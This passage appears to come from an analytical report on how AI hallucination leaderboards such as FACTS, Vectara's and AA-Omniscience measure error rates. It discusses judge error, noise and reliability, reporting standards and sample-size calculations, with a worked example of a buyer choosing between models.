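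The judges' error rates probably differ between models. At the rates above, even a model with no grounded responses would score 42%, yet OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%. Disqualified answers may explain part of the gap. To explain the rest, the judges must have been stricter with o4-mini than with the models in the labeled sample.

A panel seems less necessary when there is an answer key. For the memory questions, Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone as from a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4.

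### How the order changes between the four parts

The table shows six of the 15 models in the December 2025 results, with each model's rank in parentheses.

| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% (1) | 69.0% (4) | 46.1% (2) | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% (2) | 74.2% (1) | 46.9% (1) | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) |
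| GPT-5 | 61.8% (3) | 69.6% (3) | 44.1% (3) | 55.8% (5) | 77.7% (2) |
| Grok 4 | 53.6% (4) | 54.7% (10) | 25.7% (14) | 58.6% (3) | 75.3% (3) |
| o3 | 52.0% (5) | 36.2% (14) | 39.9% (8) | 57.1% (4) | 74.8% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% (8) | 69.9% (2) | 41.0% (6) | 30.7% (9) | 60.0% (15) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second at answering from a document and last at answering with web search. The choice of questions may have contributed to this difference, because Google removed from the search test every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Other models may still have been able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

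The parts still had different leaders in March 2026. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.2 first on Grounding (76.17%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%). According to The Aggregate Digest (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the highest average, at 67.71%. That is about a point below Gemini 3 Pro's average in December, so Google had evidently rescored the older model or dropped it from the table.

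### Noise or different abilities

Two tests can rank the same models differently because of sampling error or because they measure different abilities. The 15 models in the FACTS suite form 105 pairs, and 48 of these change order between Grounding and Search, compared with about 52 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

In 21 of the 48 reversals, the gap on at least one test is within the 95% margin for an unpaired comparison, so the reversal could be due to chance. In the other 27, the gaps on both tests exceed that margin. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash beats o3 by 33.7 points on Grounding and loses to it by 14.8 points on Search, gaps of about 22 and 10 standard errors.

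A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates how much noise weakens the correlation between two tests:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the models. It can be estimated for the FACTS tests from their published intervals:

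| | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the 15 scores | 169 | 44 |
| Average squared standard error | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reliability | 1 − 1.5/169 = 0.99 | 1 − 1.0/44 = 0.98 |

If both tests measured the same ability, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.98 (the square root of 0.99 × 0.98), but the actual correlation is 0.18. Correcting for noise leaves it at 0.18, and adding more questions would hardly change it. With only fifteen models, the estimate is imprecise. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from −0.37 to 0.63, all of it far below 0.98.

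Noise matters more on small tests. The eight published scores from NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which used 30 prompts per chatbot, have a reliability of about 0.70. Two audits of that size would correlate at only about 0.70 even if they measured the same ability. Reliability also falls when the models' true scores are close together. If the leaders' true scores have a standard deviation of one point and each measurement has a standard error of one point, reliability among the leaders is 0.5, however well the test separates strong models from weak ones.

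The calculation covers only random error. A judge that is stricter with one model than another also lowers the correlation between tests, and this can look like a difference in ability.

### Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok-3

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on AA-Omniscience from Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. At about the same time, Vectara measured its hallucination rate at 13.6% on the new summarization test. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro leads on memory by 13 points but is 5.2 points behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding, or about 3.5 standard errors. Two organizations with different judges thus found that its advantage in recall did not carry over to supplied documents.

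Even on a single set of replies, the ranking depends on what the testers count. On the FACTS memory questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and declined 1.4%, leaving about 22% wrong. GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0% correctly but declined 67.6%, leaving about 16% wrong. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, which divides false answers by all questions not answered correctly, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate would be 94% and GPT-5 mini's 20%. Gemini 3 Pro would therefore rank ahead on accuracy but behind on hallucination rate, and sampling error plays no part in this reversal because both measures use the same replies.

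Claude 4.1 Opus, the previous leader on AA-Omniscience, was only eighth of 15 on FACTS memory. This seems to be due more to the questions than to the scoring. AA-Omniscience covers professional subjects such as law and engineering, while FACTS uses questions that many people look up, such as the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract. GPT-5's accuracy was three points higher than Claude's on AA-Omniscience and 23 points higher on FACTS. The scoring also differs, since AA-Omniscience's net score penalizes false answers and the FACTS accuracy score doesn't. But scoring the FACTS replies by the AA-Omniscience rule still leaves Claude far behind, with about −4 against about +25 for GPT-5.

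Grok-3, an xAI model, has an even wider range of results. Its hallucination rate was 2.1% on Vectara's old test. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 15.26%, or 78 of 511 responses, on the FaithJudge leaderboard, which also tests faithfulness to supplied texts but uses harder articles and a different judge. GPT-4o did slightly worse than Grok-3 there, with a rate of 15.85%, a difference of three responses. On Vectara's old test, GPT-4o did better, with a rate of 1.5%. Chance could easily explain this reversal, since neither gap is larger than about one standard error.

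Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a much worse result for Grok-3. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok-3 answered 94% of its 200 queries incorrectly, with a Wilson interval of 89.8% to 96.5%.

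The researchers asked about each excerpt only once and warn that repeating the question would probably produce different replies. But chance variation between runs could not plausibly explain the gap between 94% and 2%. The tasks have little in common. Vectara gives the model a whole article to summarize, while the Tow Center's test requires the tool to find the article and link to it. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok-3's 200 citations led to error pages, and a reply that named the right article but gave a wrong link counted as partially incorrect.

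Every model may do worse on a harder test, so comparing Grok-3 with another developer's models is more informative than comparing its own error rates across tests. On Vectara's old test, Grok-3 had a lower error rate than DeepSeek-V3 (3.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (14.3%). In the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek's search tool misattributed 115 of the 200 excerpts (57.5%), and Grok-3's error rate was more than 36 points higher. Even if the researchers counted misattributions and incorrect answers slightly differently, that gap is about nine standard errors. The reversal is therefore real, though it may reflect the companies' search systems more than their language models.

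### Whether one combined score is defensible

Google argues that a single score averaged across tests is more balanced than any one test because people use models in many ways. The data partly support this. The correlations between the four FACTS parts are all positive, from 0.08 to 0.53, so models that do well on one part tend to do somewhat better on the others. The average also has a smaller sampling error than most of the parts, and a developer can't reach the top by tuning a model for one task.

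The main argument against the average is that its weights are arbitrary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same average, but GPT-5 is 13.8 points better with web search and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 7.4 points better from memory, so few buyers would regard them as interchangeable. Cheng and colleagues themselves write that analyzing the tasks separately "yields the most complete insight."

The parts also have unequal influence on the average, despite their equal weights. Scores range from 15.8% to 76.4% on the memory test but only from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test, so memory accounts for about 48% of the variance in the average and search for about 10%. Standardizing the scores first would even out their influence, but each model's score would then depend on which other models are in the table.

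Subtracting the FACTS Score from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate either, because incomplete answers and refusals count as failures. On the image test, GPT-5 failed 55.9% of the questions, but only 35.3% of its responses contained a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads that test on accuracy but ranks fifth when models are scored only on contradictions. An average across different leaderboards would be even harder to interpret, because Vectara's rate is a percentage of summaries and Artificial Analysis' rate is a percentage of missed questions.

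The weights given to the four FACTS parts can change which model ranks higher in 75 of the 105 pairs. In the other 30, one model is ahead on all four parts. A combined score is reasonable for a first selection when the intended use is broad or unknown, but a buyer who knows the use can choose better weights. For example, if a product only answers from documents or searches the web, Gemini 3 Pro has the higher weighted score when documents make up less than about 79% of the work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does when they make up more.

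## What a published hallucination rate should report

Several organizations have published advice on reporting test results. Most recommend reporting an uncertainty interval, the number of items and the settings. They give less guidance on refusals and changes in the test, which can move a hallucination rate by more than sampling error does.

### Existing guidance

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, using clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, collecting several answers per question to reduce noise, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand the smallest difference the test can detect. He also suggests reducing noise by reading the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This works for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single token, but not for a summary, where an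 error can occur anywhere in the text.

Miller also proposes a table that lists the number of questions in each test and puts the standard error in parentheses beside each score, with a second table for the differences between models and their confidence intervals. In his invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the other by 2.5. Only the loss is statistically significant, because that test has 5,000 questions, while the other two have 164 questions and 250 groups of related questions. A reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought, although the only firm evidence favors Galleon. The paper covers sampling error and treats the grades as correct, so its method doesn't account for a judge's mistakes.

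The US standards agency NIST published two documents on the subject in early 2026. The first, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is AI 800-2, a draft guide for technical staff who test models. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version as of early December. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that testers quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also warns that the statistics may not account for prompt format.

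The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, and argue that a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. This is a good reason to repeat runs when testing consistency. For estimating a single hallucination rate, adding new items usually helps more than repeating the same ones, so leaderboards should have to report their number of repetitions but not meet a fixed minimum.

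NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarizes AI 800-3, a February 2026 document that separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population and is too large for the test questions alone. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions without firm evidence that they would differ on others. Anyone who publishes an interval should say which kind of accuracy it describes.

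NIST also recommends a method that other fields use widely, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question at the same time. In its simplest form, if *p* is the probability of a correct answer,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

NIST estimated each question's difficulty from every model's answers and, on data from 22 models, often got narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages give, though the method requires more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions, since a question that strong models miss and weak models answer correctly may have a wrong answer key. NIST tried the method on three tests of accuracy, so its value for judged hallucinations is still unknown.

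The most detailed advice on automatic judges is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which a group of nine countries and the European Union issued in July. It recommends comparing an automatic judge's decisions with people's on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make results more reliable. It also recommends numbering test versions, recording which company served the model, and reporting the reasoning effort next to each result. It does not specify which of these a tester with little money should do first.

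Epoch AI, though a small research group, runs each model at its default temperature, usually 8 or 16 times per test, and publishes most of its logs, so anyone can read the answers and see how each was scored. It also says that grants and donations pay for most of the work. However, its charts show one standard error on either side of the score, which corresponds to a 68% interval, not a 95% one. Two such bars of equal length stop overlapping when the gap between the scores is only 1.4 times the standard error of that gap, so a reader who takes separate bars as proof of a difference will often be wrong.

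Following the author checklist of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, would prevent that mistake. According to the checklist, as reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. It also includes a warning against symmetric bars that extend below an error rate of zero.

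### Whether any rule requires it

This advice is voluntary for leaderboards. The closest thing to a rule is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. But the code applies to its signatories' own safety evaluations, so it doesn't oblige Vectara or Artificial Analysis to publish an uncertainty interval.

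In US federal procurement, NIST has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a shared AI platform for government agencies. GSA expects guidance on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and hands-on testing in real federal work. This helps buyers but places no duty on the companies that publish rates. A public or private buyer can create one by asking in a tender for the counts behind any hallucination rate a seller quotes.

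### A proposed standard

The following list combines the existing advice with the problems found in actual leaderboards.

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| Raw counts and the denominator | The same false answers gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 26% or 58%, depending on the denominator |
| Answer rate, with bounds on the rate over all items | Declining a fifth of the articles leaves the overall rate uncertain by about 19 points |
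| A 95% interval and its method | The textbook formula gives a perfect score on 30 items an interval of no width |
| Paired differences between models | A gap between 5% and 6% can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many failures the models share |
| Number of clusters, such as source documents or claims | NewsGuard's 30 prompts cover only ten claims |
| Replies per item | Repetition narrows some errors and leaves others unchanged |
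| Exact prompt, temperature and reasoning effort | GPT-5's accuracy on one test ran from 28% to 41% depending on effort |
| Judge's version, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model | A judge that errs more on one model can reverse a ranking |
| Audit of the answer key | With 3% of keys wrong, a model that never errs can have a measured rate of 4.3% |
| Test version, with old and new scores side by side | A new test moved one model from 44th place to first |
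| Rank intervals or tiers | A model in the middle of a crowded table may fit ten or more positions |
| Who pays for the test, and what the testers sell | Vectara sells the detector that judges its leaderboard |

A leaderboard should first publish a file with the verdict on every item for every model. Outsiders could use it to calculate the counts, intervals, paired differences and rank intervals. If the file also recorded which items share a source, they could calculate clustered standard errors. The text of the items could stay private, because item numbers are enough to match verdicts across models. For 100 models and 7,731 articles, the file would hold about 773,000 verdicts and take up less than a megabyte at one character per verdict.

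The next table compares the standard with the November 2025 announcement of Vectara's current test and with the description of AA-Omniscience v1.1 in the methodology that Artificial Analysis published in late 2026. "Absent" means only that the item is missing from that document.

| Item | Vectara | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and denominator | Partly: number of articles and denominator, but no counts of flagged summaries | Partly: number of questions only |
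| Answer rate with bounds | Partly: answer rate without bounds | Absent |
| Interval and method | Absent | Absent |
| Paired differences | Absent | Absent |
| Clusters | Absent | Absent |
| Replies per item | Absent | Met: one |
| Prompt, temperature, effort | Partly: full prompt only | Partly: temperature rule; effort appears in the names of results |
| Judge version and error rates | Partly: judge named, without a version number | Partly: judge and its effort setting |
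| Answer-key audit | Not applicable | Partly: faulty questions corrected, but no number given |
| Old and new scores | Absent | Partly: version number and a warning not to compare scores |
| Rank intervals or tiers | Absent | Absent |
| Funding and sales | Partly: the post advertises the detector | Absent |

A leaderboard's other pages can fill some of these gaps. Jackson and colleagues' paper on AA-Omniscience defines the denominator and includes the launch prompt, and the results page charts old and new net scores together, but a reader still has to find three documents to interpret a single percentage.

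Each result should also have its settings listed next to it, including temperature. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Two neighboring rows may therefore come from different temperatures, and readers can't tell which ones from the general rule alone.

Vectara gives greater statistical power as a reason for its larger dataset but doesn't state what difference the new test can detect.

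Other testers already publish some of the missing items, so a leaderboard could copy most of the standard from them. Google's FACTS tables include a 95% interval for each part, Google DeepMind's exam of elementary questions has intervals that account for related questions, and SHROOM-Visions includes rank intervals.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and testers commonly aim for 80%. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each model gets its own set of items, the number of items needed per model is

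7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With about half as many items, a measured gap equal to the true gap would be significant. But chance pushes the measured gap below the true one half the time, so the test would miss the difference half the time.

When both models get the same items, the number depends on *d*, the share of items that exactly one of them fails:

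7.85 × (*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Comparison | Telling 4% from 5% | Telling 5% from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each model | 6,700 per model | 430 per model |
| Same items, half of the better model's failures shared | 3,900 | 310 |
| Same items, three-quarters shared | 2,300 | 230 |
| Same items, all shared | 780 | 150 |

Miller generally recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on detecting a gap of three points under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable. That is too few for hallucination rates, which are often low and close together. If two models with rates near 5% answer the same 1,000 items and share half of their failures, their rates must differ by about two points for the comparison to have 80% power.

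Collecting several replies to each item also makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example of 198 questions, where answers vary a great deal from one reply to the next, collecting ten replies per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

These numbers assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge has the error rates FaithJudge showed on hard summaries, and that these are the same for both models. True rates of 4% and 5% would then appear as about 16.0% and 16.7%. Because the gap is smaller and the noise is larger, telling the models apart would take about 46,000 items per model instead of 6,700. The judge would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary articles, but adding a thousand articles can still help less than improving the judge.

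### A buyer's decision

Suppose an insurer needs summaries of 100,000 claim files a year. Model A would cost $30,000 a year more than model B. A public leaderboard lists hallucination rates of 4% for A and 5% for B. The insurer estimates that each hallucination costs $20 in staff time to find and correct.

The first thing to calculate is the smallest difference that would change the choice:

extra cost of A / (number of documents × cost of an error) = $30,000 / (100,000 × $20) = 1.5 percentage points

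A's one-point lead would prevent 1,000 errors and save $20,000, which is less than A's extra cost. Based on the public figures, the insurer should therefore buy B, even if A's lead is statistically beyond doubt.

If each error cost $200 because some led to wrong payments, the break-even difference would be 0.15 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small between models with hallucination rates near 5% would take more than 300,000 articles per model, but the insurer doesn't need to detect it. When a choice can't wait for better evidence, the sensible rule is to buy A if the best estimate of its lead is above break-even, whether or not the lead is statistically significant. If the true lead is close to break-even, the wrong choice costs little.

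Significance tests help someone who publishes a ranking avoid announcing a difference that doesn't exist. A buyer such as the insurer has to choose one of the models anyway, so uncertainty mainly affects whether to collect more evidence first.

In this case more evidence is cheap. The insurer could have both models summarize the same 300 claim files and pay staff to check the 600 summaries without knowing which model wrote them. At ten minutes per summary and $50 an hour, the check would cost $5,000. Here is a possible result:

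| | Files |
|---|---|
| Only A hallucinated | 9 |
| Only B hallucinated | 24 |
| Both hallucinated | 6 |
| Neither hallucinated | 261 |

A failed on 15 files (5%) and B on 30 (10%). The five-point gap has a paired standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7 points, almost all of it above the break-even point of 1.5. A would prevent an estimated 5,000 errors a year, worth $100,000, for an extra $30,000. The test reversed the decision, although it used less than a twentieth as many documents as the leaderboard.

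### When a small private test is worth more than a public rank

The public gap is more precise, but it describes other documents. On 7,731 articles, the gap between two models near 5% has an unpaired standard error of about 0.35 points. Let *t* be the typical amount by which the gap between two models changes from the public articles to the buyer's own files. The typical error of the public figure, as a guide to the buyer's files, is then

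√(0.35² + *t*²)

The private test has a standard error of 1.9 points and no such change to allow for, so it is the better guide whenever *t* is more than about 1.9 points. Nobody has measured *t* for claim files. When Vectara changed its articles and prompt, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite moved by more than seven points. That pair is an unusually striking case, but it shows that differences this large occur. A newspaper that summarizes short news stories could expect a smaller *t* on a test made of news stories, and might learn more from the public rank than from testing 300 of its own articles.

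An even smaller test can rule out a bad choice. Suppose a model with a public rate of 4% hallucinates on 12 of a buyer's first 60 documents, a rate of 20% with a Wilson interval of 11.8% to 31.8%. The whole interval is above 4%, so the buyer can tell without checking more documents that the public rate doesn't apply. It is harder to confirm a low rate with a small sample, since a model with no hallucinations in 100 documents could still have a true rate of 3.7% by the same method.

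The buyer should run the final comparison on documents that were not used to improve the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may suit those documents, and the measured rate will be too low. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the number of items matters more than the percentage. A buyer with 400 files who kept only a quarter of them for the comparison would have 100, too few to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate reliably. Setting aside 300 and tuning on the other 100 would be better.

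### Cost, clutter and false precision

Leaderboard operators could meet most of this standard with little extra work, because they already have the counts, settings and verdicts, and a computer can calculate the intervals in seconds. Artificial Analysis already calculates confidence intervals for GDPval-AA, its test of professional work. Vectara ran many older models on its new articles, so it had both the old and new rates for them and could have printed them in one table.

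Labeling 600 summaries by hand for one model takes 100 hours at ten minutes each, so a leaderboard with 100 models would need 10,000 hours. Testers could reasonably label only the leading models and the ones whose order buyers ask about. For the rest, they could run a second judge and publish both rates. A large disagreement between the judges is a reason not to trust the order, though agreement doesn't prove that either judge is right.

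Clutter is a fair complaint about a table with twelve extra columns. The main table needs only a few of the items, and the rest can go on a page for each model. For the model in the earlier example that summarized four-fifths of Vectara's articles, an entry might read:

*3.7% of summaries (231 of 6,239; 95% interval 3.3–4.2%, sampling error only). Declined 19.3% of articles.*

This takes two short lines and prevents most misreadings of the rate. Rounding the rates to whole numbers can hide changes between versions, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. Printing the counts shows those changes without suggesting that the decimal places are meaningful.

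The third and more serious objection is that an interval that covers only sampling error can make a rate look more trustworthy than it is, especially on a large test, where the interval is narrow but the judge's errors remain. Some readers might be better off with a bare percentage because it doesn't look like a careful measurement.

Testers should report the interval, because it covers the one source of error they can calculate easily, and print the other sources of error beside it. For o3-mini-high in the FaithJudge comparison, an entry of "12.5% (±3 from the choice of items; 5.7–18.4% across three judges)" would show a buyer that collecting more responses could not resolve the disagreement between judges. Testers who have used only one judge and have never checked its verdicts against people's should state that next to the interval.
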